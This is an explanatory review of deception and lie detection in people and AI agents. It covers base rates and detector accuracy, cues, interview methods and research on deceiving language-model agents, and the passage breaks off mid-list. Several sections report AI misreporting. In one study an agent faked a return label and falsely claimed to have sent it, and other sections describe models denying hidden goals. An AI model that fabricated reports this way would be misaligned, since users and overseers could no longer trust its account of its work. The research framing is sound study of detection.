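# Detecting and Preventing Deception in People and Artificial Agents

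## What counts as deception, and how is detection measured?

Deception is intentionally leading someone to believe something that one takes to be false, in order to gain something by it. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people recognise deception in each other, and which cues (features of speech or behaviour) differ between liars and truth-tellers. Computer scientists later asked how one program can detect that another is giving it false information, how people deal with animated characters that mislead or question them, and, more recently, whether anyone can tell when a language model is lying. Both fields distinguish the same three roles: a deceiver who misleads, a target who is meant to believe the falsehood, and a detector, human or machine, who judges whether deception took place. The target and detector are often the same person.

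The two fields do not always count the same things as deception, and some disagreements about how well a method works are really about what it should detect.

### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

Lying is one of several forms of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, under which a liar makes a statement to another person, believing it false and intending the other person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his Fascist interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, convinced that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the statement is true, but under this definition the prisoner still lied.

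A statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it, but most philosophers treat "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that deception occurs only if the target forms a false belief. Under a strict reading of this definition, you could never catch someone deceiving you, because a target who sees through the attempt doesn't hold the false belief. Detection research therefore counts attempts to deceive, whether or not they succeed.

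People can also deceive without lying. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she went on a date with the ex the night before. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter, and a detector that looks only for false statements will miss it. A person can also deceive by staying silent while someone else draws the wrong conclusion. This isn't a lie, because the person makes no statement, unless the silence has an agreed meaning. A California court found a prospective juror guilty of perjury for failing to raise a hand, because silence in that room meant "no".

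Honest error is not deception. Someone who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, may lead a listener to believe falsely that the talk is about C. S. Lewis, but most philosophers would say that the speaker has not deceived the listener. Language models make many errors called hallucinations, which are fluent text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its sources, such as a citation of an article that does not exist. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts falsehoods as deception when they start to look strategic: they become more likely as the system stands to gain more from them, they recur in similar situations, and they measurably change what the receiver believes and does. An invented citation that happens to please one user does not meet these criteria. The rubric for labelling model answers in *Confidently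 Deceptive* (2026) excludes more cases, including openly harmful advice that conceals nothing, and a deceptive plan that the model considers in its reasoning but drops from its answer.

Psychologists mostly agree that deception requires an intention to mislead and disbelief in what is communicated. DePaulo and DePaulo (1989) called it a communicator's "deliberate attempt to foster in others a belief" that the communicator considers untrue. Masip and colleagues (2004) found that most researchers' definitions include both elements, while only a few mention objective falsity. This definition suits laboratory studies in which students lie about their opinions, but it leaves out what the deceiver hopes to gain and how the deceiver decides what to say. It also assumes that the communicator has beliefs and intentions, which is disputed for software.

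### Deception by software

"Virtual agent" can mean three rather different things. The first is a program in a simulation that has explicit goals and exchanges messages with other programs. The second is an animated character with a face and a voice that talks to a person. The third and newest is the language-model agent, a language model with access to tools that can send email, order goods or edit files for a user and then report what it did.

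Researchers who built multiagent systems long assumed that the agents were benevolent, meaning that each passed on information in good faith. Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, objected that this assumption "is rarely valid in the real world". A system that pools advice from several sources, human or artificial, has no defence against a source that slants its advice unless its designers build one in.

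Agent researchers who dropped the assumption needed a definition that a programmer could implement. Ştefan Sarkadi's chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020), edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, defines a Deceiver as an agent that intends to make a target believe something the Deceiver itself believes is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Sarkadi pits the Deceiver against an Interrogator whose goal is to learn the truth. Both use the belief-desire-intention design, in which a program stores its beliefs, goals and commitments separately. In one of these programs, a car dealer deceives a customer to sell a car.

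Theory of mind makes the dealer a deceiver in this sense. It is the ability to represent what others believe and want, including what they believe about oneself. In an old joke in the encyclopedia, Pavel, on a train from Moscow, tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar and says that Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think Minsk, when Pavel is in fact going to Pinsk. To plan such a double bluff, Pavel would need a belief about Trofim's belief about Pavel's honesty. To see through it, Trofim needs a belief about that belief of Pavel's. Theory of mind is therefore as useful for detecting deception as it is for deceiving. A customer who can work out what the dealer wants, and what the dealer thinks the customer already knows, has a reason to doubt the statement that is meant to deceive.

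Sarkadi's definition also has gaps. Sarkadi notes that an agent can lie, or talk with no regard for the truth, without any model of its listener, and the definition excludes such an agent even when it misleads its listener. The simulations also produced "unintended deception", in which the target ends up with a false belief although the other agent did not try to deceive it. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because they lack the list of beliefs that a researcher can read in a belief-desire-intention program. One solution is to define belief and intention through behaviour alone. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does so for causal games, which are diagrams of who decides what, with what information and for what payoff. In these games, agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief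 about the proposition, and S does not believe it.

Researchers who test language-model agents often set intention aside. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday errands in simulated applications and put them under pressure, such as a purported order from a superior or a corrupted file. They counted an agent's report as deceptive if it materially misled the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. One errand was to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent reported this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label, and it received the higher score for completing the task.

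Zhang and colleagues sort misleading reports into falsification (an explicit claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving a material fact out of a report that implies it is complete) and equivocation (evasive wording about a problem). An agent that fails and admits the failure has not deceived. The scheme still relies on a mental concept, because concealment requires that the agent already knew the omitted fact. To address this, Zhang and colleagues use a timing rule under which an agent can know the result of an action no earlier than the turn after taking it.

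Judging deception by an agent's record alone leaves out the reason for the misleading report. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it trades on insider information, and the second determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, and anyone who judged by the record alone would call it a deceiver. But nothing in the machine chose the denial for its effect on the user. Biasing the coins toward this outcome would make it more common without giving the machine a motive.

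A user deciding whether to rely on a system's report doesn't need to know whether a false statement came from habit or strategy, but someone predicting what the system will do when the stakes rise, or when it notices an auditor, does. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) draw on the study of animals to distinguish levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot stop. A dog that has learned to whine at the door when it only wants to play may be repeating whatever opened the door last time. A poker player bluffs to change an opponent's beliefs, and would act differently against a different opponent. Telling habit from strategy requires varying the target. If the dog still whines when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. Smith and colleagues warn that a detector that succeeds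 on habits may fail on strategies, or the reverse, and that many published tests mix the two.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A detector can catch a lie or miss it, and it can clear an honest statement or wrongly flag it. The share of lies it catches is called its sensitivity, or true positive rate. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements it flags. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts, on both lies and honest statements, that are correct.

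Accuracy alone is a poor measure of lie detection because it depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. If 5% of statements are lies, a judge who believes everything is 95% accurate but never catches a lie. People also tend to believe what they are told. As *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) recounts, this truth bias makes them better at recognising truths than lies, and overall they are right only about 54% of the time when half the statements are lies. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of believing everything by averaging the share of lies caught and the share of truths correctly identified. The judge who believes everything gets 0% on lies and 100% on truths, for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

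On the same 1,000 statements, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of truths has a balanced accuracy of 0.8.

| | Lies | Truths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the detector's 230 accusations, 40 are right, or about 17%. There are nineteen truths for every lie, so even its modest error rate on truths produces more wrong accusations than right ones. In general, with base rate *b*, share of lies caught *s* and false positive rate *f*, the share of accusations that are right is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If the base rate were 50%, the same detector would be right in 80% of its accusations. At a base rate of 5%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% for half of them to be right.

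The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by an American scientific advisory body, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included ten spies, and assumed a test more accurate than the polygraph was likely to be. If the test were set to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people would fail, 1,598 of them loyal employees. If it were set to reduce false positives, only 41 people would fail, two of them spies, and the other eight spies would pass. If the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The base rate, meaning the share of people tested who are guilty, mattered more than the test's accuracy or how strictly it was set, so a method that is useful in a criminal investigation may be close to useless for screening a workforce.

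Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a statement is flagged as a lie. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truths. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of lies caught against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures how well the scores separate lies from truths. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen truth, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

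AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it does not depend on the base rate or the choice of threshold, but for the same reason it can make a detector look better than it would be in use. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect falsified reports, and it reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 7 of the 37 falsifying runs. At 5%, it caught all 37. Which result matters more in practice depends on how many honest turns the probe monitors for each dishonest one and on who has to investigate the alarms.

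### Ground truth

Calculating any of the numbers above requires knowing, independently of the detector, which statements were deceptive. This knowledge is called the study's ground truth, and it is harder to obtain than a detector.

Researchers studying people can be sure who lied if they tell some participants to lie, often about a mock crime, but those participants are following instructions and have little to lose. Real investigations have higher stakes, but the truth is harder to establish. The National Research Council found that field studies of the polygraph often had no clear and independent determination of the truth, and included cases whose outcome the examination itself had affected. For example, a failed test may lead to a confession, which is then counted as proof that the test was right. The council judged such studies highly likely to overestimate accuracy. The scores of programs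 that classify written lies also depend on whether anyone verified the labels. Speakers can also be wrong about whether their own answers are true. An employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may be unsure what counts and believe that a truthful "no" is a lie.

A software agent's log shows what it did and what information it was shown, but not always what it believed. If an agent reports that it deleted some emails and the log shows no deletions, the report is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's belief as its criterion. It covers knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes are false, even if they turn out to be true. Some contradict a fact given earlier in the conversation, so a reader can label them from the transcript. Others can't be labelled that way. For example, two models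 trained differently may deny having a certain hidden goal in identical words, but only the one that has the goal is lying.

Researchers usually avoid having to check a model's beliefs by giving it a reason to lie and assuming that it still believes what it said before. Smith and colleagues found two problems with this assumption. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent whose facility may have been breached, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The test would label this answer dishonest, though it reads like fiction written on request. In another trial, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini maintained this so firmly under ordinary questioning that the researchers think the instruction changed its belief,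 in which case it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. Checking beliefs directly doesn't solve the problem because, as Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?*, proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

### Three aims of prevention

Responses to deception include detection and prevention. Preventive measures can focus on the deceiver, the incentives to deceive, or the target. Evidence that a measure works on one of these is weak evidence about whether it works on the others.

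Changing the deceiver means making a person or model less inclined or less able to mislead, for instance by training a model to admit failure. Changing the incentives makes deception less rewarding without changing the deceiver's character, through penalties, a lost reputation, or a reward that no longer goes to the agent with the fake return label. Protecting the target means trying to make any remaining attempts fail or do less damage, for instance by showing the user the log beside the agent's report. But a target who learns general suspicion will believe fewer true statements as well as fewer lies.

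Accuracy matters more when a test is used to punish people than when it is used to deter them. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might deter spies even with a threshold so lenient that it caught few of them, provided that employees believed in the test and did not know the threshold. But an employer who dismissed everyone flagged by the detector in the table would dismiss nearly five honest people for every liar.

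## How well do people detect lies?

Without aids, people distinguish lies from truths slightly better than chance. The standard estimate of 54% accuracy comes from Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 strangers, who each made one statement lasting a little under a minute. Half of the statements were lies. The judges had to decide immediately, without training, a polygraph or any chance to check the statements.

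Average accuracy varies little from study to study. It ranged from 31% to 73%, but results were most scattered in studies with few judgments, where chance matters most. Bond and DePaulo describe a recurring pattern in which a researcher blames low accuracy on a flaw in earlier methods, corrects the flaw and runs a new study. Accuracy sometimes rises, but it has never reached a level of much practical use.

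The advantage over chance is real, but it is only a few percentage points. It is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study when measured against how much judges differ from one another, because judges differ very little in this ability. It is still of little help to someone deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

### Experts, faces and voices

Police officers, judges and psychiatrists detect lies no better than anyone else. In 19 studies, professionals and laypeople judged the same statements, and Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in their accuracy. Across the whole literature, professionals were somewhat more suspicious. They believed 52% of statements, while others believed 56%. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies and also found no advantage for professionals. Neither experience nor confidence predicted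 accuracy, so a detective's certainty is poor evidence that a suspect is lying.

People detect lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who did both. In experiments that compared formats directly, judges also did worst with silent video, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone and video with sound. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2025) also found that the format of the statements made no significant difference to judges' accuracy.

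Bond and DePaulo think people detect lies poorly from silent video because the popular image of a liar is largely visual. People imagine someone tormented, who fidgets and cannot meet their eye, and they compare the speaker with that image when they have no sound to go on. Honest people who badly want to be believed can look tormented too. On silent video, observers believed 54% of speakers who had no special motive to convince them, but only 47% of those who had one. Motivation made no difference to how truthful the speakers sounded. American courts still instruct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

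Some circumstances improve accuracy by a few points, though it remains low. Judges who had seen or heard the speaker before were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not. Experiments also suggest that unprepared lies are somewhat easier to spot than prepared ones.

### What liars do differently

People may detect lies poorly because liars give them little to notice. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) combined 120 samples comparing the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers, and found that most of the 158 cues studied had little or no relation to lying. The median effect was *d* = 0.10, meaning that the averages for liars and truth-tellers were a tenth of a standard deviation apart. If half the statements were lies, someone who called a statement a lie whenever such a cue was closer to the liars' average than to the truth-tellers' would be right about 52% of the time.

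*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares many of these results with the correlations between each cue and judges' suspicion. In both columns below, a positive number means more of the cue goes with more lying or more suspicion, and zero means no relation.

| Cue | Correlation with judges' suspicion | Correlation with actual lying |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker seems indifferent | 0.42 | 0.45 |
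| Speaker seems cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Voice sounds direct and engaged | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Number of details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Account seems internally inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| High pitch | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Speaker seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Account is plausible | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Gaze aversion | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The cues that correlate most strongly with lying have been measured in few speakers. Apparent indifference has the highest correlation, 0.45, but researchers measured it in only 100 speakers. They measured eye contact in 1,491 and found no relation to lying. The number of details, measured in 883 speakers, is the best-supported of the stronger cues. A rule that labeled the less detailed half of the statements as lies would be right about 58% of the time.

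Even these effect sizes may be too large. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke used simulations to show how selective publication and small studies can exaggerate a cue's strength. If journals favour positive findings, a small study is likely to be published only when chance has exaggerated its effect. Later research shows a similar pattern, as a cue's estimated effect tends to shrink the longer researchers study it.

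Many people believe that liars avert their gaze, but this is one of the weakest cues to deception. In a survey covering 58 countries, summarised in *Police officers' beliefs* (2017), 64% of participants named gaze aversion as a sign of lying, while 28% named nervousness. When fifty active deception researchers were recently surveyed about eight cues, more than 80% agreed on only one point, that liars and truth-tellers do not differ in gaze aversion. About 70% thought that liars give fewer details, and nearly as many thought that liars are no more nervous than truth-tellers. Yet DePaulo and colleagues had estimated almost equal effects for these two cues, 0.30 for details and 0.27 for nervousness. It isn't clear what evidence led so many researchers to accept details as a cue but not nervousness.

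### Wrong cues or weak cues?

The mismatch over gaze suggests that people detect lies poorly because they watch for the wrong cues. If so, teaching them the right ones would make them better at it. Alternatively, people may use roughly the right cues but find them too weak to rely on, in which case even a perfectly informed judge would often be wrong.

Hartwig and Bond tested these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge something they can't observe directly. A doctor inferring cancer from symptoms faces the same kind of problem. The model separates what the cues reveal from what the judge makes of them. Accuracy is then a product:

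*r*(accuracy) = *R*(deception) × *R*(judgment) × *G*

Here *R*(deception) measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from all the measured cues together, and *R*(judgment) measures how well a similar formula can predict the judges' verdicts. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It would be 1 if judges weighted the cues in the way that best separates lies from truths, and low if they relied on the wrong ones.

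As a hypothetical example, if *R*(deception) is 0.35, *R*(judgment) is 0.6 and *G* is 0.9, accuracy is a correlation of 0.19, close to what Bond and DePaulo found. Teaching the judges the ideal weights would raise *G* to 1 and accuracy to 0.21. Doubling the difference between how liars and truth-tellers behave would instead double accuracy to 0.38. If *G* were 0.3, teaching would improve accuracy much more.

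Hartwig and Bond pooled 153 samples of speakers and calculated how strongly each behaviour correlated with judges' suspicion, instead of asking judges what they relied on. Judges were most suspicious of people who seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or whose accounts seemed inconsistent. People say that they look for shifty eyes, but eye contact was more weakly correlated with suspicion (−0.15) than most of the cues.

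The cues that correlated with suspicion were mostly the same ones that correlated with lying. The two sets of correlations were themselves correlated, at 0.59 in one comparison and 0.72 in another, and the full lens-model analysis showed a very strong match between the formula that predicts suspicion from cues and the one that predicts lying. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people rarely rely on the wrong cues, and that they are inaccurate mostly because the cues are weak.

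The word "rely" may overstate the evidence, because a correlation between plausibility and suspicion doesn't prove that judges used plausibility. They may have noticed something else that usually accompanies it. Some of the cues are also impressions that can't be counted the way blinks can, and rating a story implausible is already close to judging it a lie. But neither problem makes the objective cues any stronger. Bogaard and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the hope that people just need more knowledge. Participants with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies.

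### Why lies might show, or not

Theories of deception differ over whether lying should produce cues at all. Ekman and Friesen proposed the oldest modern account in 1969, arguing that liars unintentionally reveal their feelings. A liar with a lot at stake must hide both the truth and the guilt or fear that comes with lying. People control their faces well, their hands less well and their legs and feet least, so the signs should appear below the neck. A related idea is that concealed emotion shows in micro-expressions, which are facial expressions that last a fraction of a second.

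The evidence for leakage is weak. In studies using silent video, judges could not tell lies from truths whether they saw only the face or only the body. Ekman and Friesen had expected them to fail only with the face. Three-quarters of the researchers in the survey of experts thought that micro-expressions had little or no scientific support as an explanation of cues. The American airport security agency nevertheless based a programme for spotting dangerous passengers largely on these ideas. In 2017 government auditors reported that the agency lacked valid evidence for most of the programme's revised behavioural indicators.

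Four-factor theory, which Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal set out in 1981, adds other ways lying might affect behaviour. Lying may cause physiological arousal, provoke emotions such as guilt, demand more thought than telling the truth, and lead liars to control their behaviour so tightly that they seem stiff. Some findings fit the theory. Liars' pupils are more dilated and their voices are higher, which suggests tension, and their accounts are less detailed, as one might expect if they have to invent them. But fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words show no consistent link to lying. Arousal could also make a liar move more while self-control makes the same liar move less, so the theory fits either result unless researchers specify in advance which factor will dominate. Innocent suspects may also be aroused, afraid and careful.

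DePaulo later offered a reason to expect only faint cues. Most lies are small, told without much guilt or effort to avoid embarrassment or make a good impression. Truth-tellers also manage the impression they make, so liars should differ from them mainly in being slightly less forthcoming and convincing. The stronger cues in the table roughly fit this prediction.

Interpersonal deception theory, which Buller and Burgoon proposed in 1996, treats a lie as part of a conversation. The liar watches the listener for signs of doubt and adjusts, while the listener tries to hide any suspicion. A cue that appears in the first minute may therefore disappear by the fifth, and a recorded monologue would be a poor guide to a live exchange. One of the theory's predictions has held up well in experiments, which found that people judged their conversation partners more truthful than outside observers did.

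Steven McCornack's information manipulation theory (1992) shifts attention from how deceivers behave to what they say. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's point that listeners expect speakers to say enough, to say what they believe is true, to stay relevant and to be clear. A deceiver secretly breaks one of these expectations while the listener assumes that it holds. When Mary's boyfriend asked about her seeing her ex, she told him that the ex was ill. She said nothing false, but she told him less than he assumed. She could do this without fidgeting or looking away, so to catch her he would need to notice that she hadn't answered the question.

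Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* rejects the idea that attending to cues is the best way to detect lies. It holds that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that listeners believe them without considering that they might be lying until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from someone else. Judging people by their manner leads to mistakes, because some truthful people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere.

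### Accuracy depends on how common lies are

Because people default to believing what they are told, they judge truths more accurately than lies. Levine and colleagues call this the veracity effect. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of statements that are lies. If that share is *b*, and people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy is 0.61 × (1 − *b*) + 0.47 × *b*.

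| Share of lies | Truths judged correctly, out of 100 statements | Lies judged correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.9 | 4.7 | 59.6% |
| 50% | 30.5 | 23.5 | 54.0% |
| 90% | 6.1 | 42.3 | 48.4% |

The judges have the same ability in every row, with a balanced accuracy of 54%. Bond and DePaulo similarly estimated that judges would be right about 60% of the time where almost nobody lies and 48% of the time where almost everybody does. They pointed out that this calculation assumes people are equally trusting everywhere. Someone buying a used car is probably more suspicious than someone asking a colleague the time, and liars who can choose where to lie will prefer places where people trust them.

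*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine, 2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis for truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of testing people on equal numbers of lies and truths. Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 faced exactly half lies. Its 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to settings where half of all statements are false. If most people are honest most of the time, as Levine maintains, that figure understates how often ordinary listeners are right.

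Levine at first regarded truth bias as lazy thinking. In his 1990 experiment with McCornack, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still believed more statements than they doubted. Levine now considers the bias useful, because conversation would hardly work without it and it usually leads to the right conclusion. Where lies are rare, a listener who believed everything would be right more often than the judges in the table. But that listener would also miss every lie, which is a serious problem when a single successful fraud does more harm than many needless doubts.

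Becoming more suspicious does not make people better at telling lies from truths. Across Bond and DePaulo's studies, groups differed mainly in how readily they called a statement a lie, so those that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that language models, even those trained to reason, are more biased than people towards believing what they are told.

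### What training adds

Bond and DePaulo left out studies that trained their judges. Across 30 studies that compared trained with untrained judges, training improved accuracy by *g* = 0.33, or a third of a standard deviation. Almost all of the improvement was in recognising lies.

If judges each assess 16 statements, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. An effect of a third of a standard deviation is then about 4 points, enough to raise average accuracy from 54% to 58%. If accuracy on truths stays at 61%, accuracy on lies must rise from 47% to about 55%. Added suspicion alone would not explain this, because it would have made the judges worse at recognising truths. A separate analysis of 16 studies found a larger effect of 0.54 standard deviations, or nearly 7 points on the same assumptions.

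Outside the laboratory, the benefit of training depends on the base rate of lies, as it did for the detector in the previous section. If 10% of statements are lies, then under the smaller estimate training raises overall accuracy from 59.6% to 60.4%, and the share of accusations that are correct from about 12% to between 13% and 14%. A trained interviewer would still accuse six or seven honest people for every liar they accuse.

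Popular training in spotting micro-expressions may not help people detect lies. In one test with real videos of people telling high-stakes lies, participants who had received this training scored below chance, as did those who had received bogus training or none.

### The case for cues

Researchers who still believe in cues reasonably object that much of this evidence comes from low-stakes lies, such as a student lying about an opinion for course credit, while leakage theory is about people with a great deal to fear. Experiments that varied speakers' motivation give this objection some support, because motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths (*d* = 0.17). But comparisons between studies showed no such advantage, and people judging serious lies, including lies by murderers, have also scored within a few points of 50%. A stronger motive affects honest speakers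 too, which may be why it makes people look deceptive without making liars much easier to identify.

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) locate the missing ability in the judge. They argue that people register lies nonconsciously, in bodily reactions and in how much they like someone, but seldom act on this because an open accusation can cost them a relationship. The information should reach awareness when being deceived would cost more than showing distrust. This might explain why people seem so poor at explicit verdicts in a laboratory, where they have little reason to care. It's less helpful to an interviewer, who needs a verdict and has no way of knowing which uneasy feelings are about a lie.

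A better argument is that weak cues can add up. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014), a later meta-analysis, examined cues in combination. Five cues that each correlated with lying at 0.20, and were unrelated to each other, would together correlate with it at about 0.45, enough to classify about 69% of statements correctly when half are lies. Real cues overlap, since a speaker who sounds detached probably also gives fewer details, so the true gain would be smaller. A formula fitted to one group of speakers will also tend to do worse on another. Still, deception may leave a trace in behaviour as a whole even though individual cues are weak.

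The remaining objection is that watching a recording differs from questioning a person. In experiments that compared the two, conversation partners were no better than onlookers at telling lies from truths, so merely taking part in the conversation doesn't seem to help. But in most of these studies, participants were not free to investigate. An interviewer can ask for details that a liar has not prepared, or hold back evidence that a liar is likely to contradict, and so create new differences between liars and truth-tellers. Outside the laboratory, people can also discover a lie later. When Park and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered a lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

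## Do interview methods and physiological tests do better?

Since the mid-2000s, psychologists have developed questioning methods meant to strengthen the weak cues to lying. Researchers began studying physiological tests in the 1930s and added measures of brain activity in the 1980s.

The interview methods depend on liars and honest people preparing differently. *Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) explains that liars know something that would expose them, so they avoid incriminating details and keep their stories simple, which makes the stories easier to repeat and gives investigators fewer leads. Honest people fear that the interviewer won't learn or believe what they know, so they tend to be forthcoming, although they rarely report everything at the first attempt. Vrij, Granhag and several of their co-authors developed some of the methods they review.

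### Making lies harder to tell

Cognitive-load interviewing assumes that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. Liars have to invent a plausible story, remember it, suppress the truth and watch the interviewer for signs of doubt. Extra demands should therefore strain them more than honest people. To add demands, interviewers have asked people to tell their story backwards, keep eye contact throughout, or remember a car's number plate while talking.

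Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017) pooled studies of this technique and two related ones: asking unexpected questions and encouraging people to say more. Overall accuracy was 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Accuracy was 67% instead of 57% on truths, and 67% instead of 47% on lies.

These figures combine human observers' verdicts with classifications by statistical formulas, which can do better than any person because researchers fit them to the data. Levine, Blair and Carpenter (2018) analysed the two separately in *A critical look at meta‐analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* and found a much smaller advantage for the new methods. They also found that accuracy in the standard interviews was unusually low, which made the new methods look better, and that the strongest support came from the least reliable data. Vrij and colleagues replied in *A re-analysis that supports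 our main results* that both teams had found a modest improvement, and that whether the standard interviews looked unusual depended on the benchmark.

Mac Giolla and Luke (2020) considered only human verdicts in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* Average accuracy was 60%, or 55% after a correction for bias, with a confidence interval that included chance. Observers who knew which cues to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The 76% is encouraging, but Mac Giolla and Luke found signs of publication bias and little research on whether liars can learn to beat the methods.

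It may also overstate what an interviewer could achieve. In their critical review, *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) point out that observers in these experiments usually judge a series of statements, so they learn what counts as a short or detailed account in that set. A police officer has one statement from one suspect and nothing to compare it with. Brennen and Magnussen suggest reanalysing the experiments using only each observer's first verdict.

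Telling a story backwards, the best-known way of adding cognitive load, has since failed a direct test. *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* (Brimbal, Jones and Quinby, 2025) is a preregistered replication of two influential experiments. Participants completed a mission, then described it both forwards and backwards in each of two interviews, lying in one and telling the truth in the other. Honest accounts were more detailed and plausible, but telling the story backwards did not widen the difference or improve the overall accuracy of people who read transcripts or watched videos of the interviews.

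Vrij and Leal (2023) replied that the new participants were less motivated than the original ones, and that observers recruited online may not have paid attention. But they agreed that interviewers should not use reverse order to add load, and said the same of eye contact and number plates. They still believe in the principle but have struggled to turn it into a useful technique. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* warns that people explaining their plans may find the task hard whether or not they are lying, which could lead to more false accusations.

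Vrij and Leal now put more weight on encouraging people to talk. An interviewer may play a recording of a very detailed account to show how much detail is wanted. A second interviewer may nod and smile, or the interviewee may sketch the scene while describing it. Interviewers may still ask for events in reverse order, but as a memory aid, because recalling an event backwards can bring back forgotten details. Honest people should have more to add at each attempt than liars who want to keep their stories simple.

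Among other details, researchers count complications in these accounts, such as two friends failing to meet because they were waiting at different entrances. Coders have to decide what qualifies, and a coder who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally favour it in borderline cases. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) reviewed 30 publications on complications. Their definitions were consistent and the results looked replicable, but the coding instructions and raw data were not public, so outsiders could not check the counts.

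Interviewers can also ask unexpected questions, since liars rehearse but can't predict everything they will be asked. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* describes an experiment in which interviewers separately questioned the members of pairs who claimed to have been together. Lying pairs agreed with each other as well as honest pairs did on questions they had expected. They agreed less on unexpected ones, such as questions about spatial details, and this difference was enough to identify between 60% and 80% of liars and truth-tellers. Honest pairs can answer such questions from a shared memory, while liars have to improvise separately. The technique is less useful with a lone suspect, because there is no second account to compare.

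### Holding back the evidence

The strategic use of evidence is a way of questioning suspects about facts the interviewer already knows. Suppose the police have camera footage of a suspect collecting a package from a deposit box at the central station at 7.30 one evening. If they start by showing the footage, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent story that fits it. Instead, they proceed as follows.

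1. The interviewer says nothing about the footage and asks the suspect for a free account of the day.
2. The interviewer asks about the suspect's movements, including questions that an honest person could answer by mentioning the station.
3. The interviewer discloses a vague version of the evidence: the police have information that the suspect recently visited the station.
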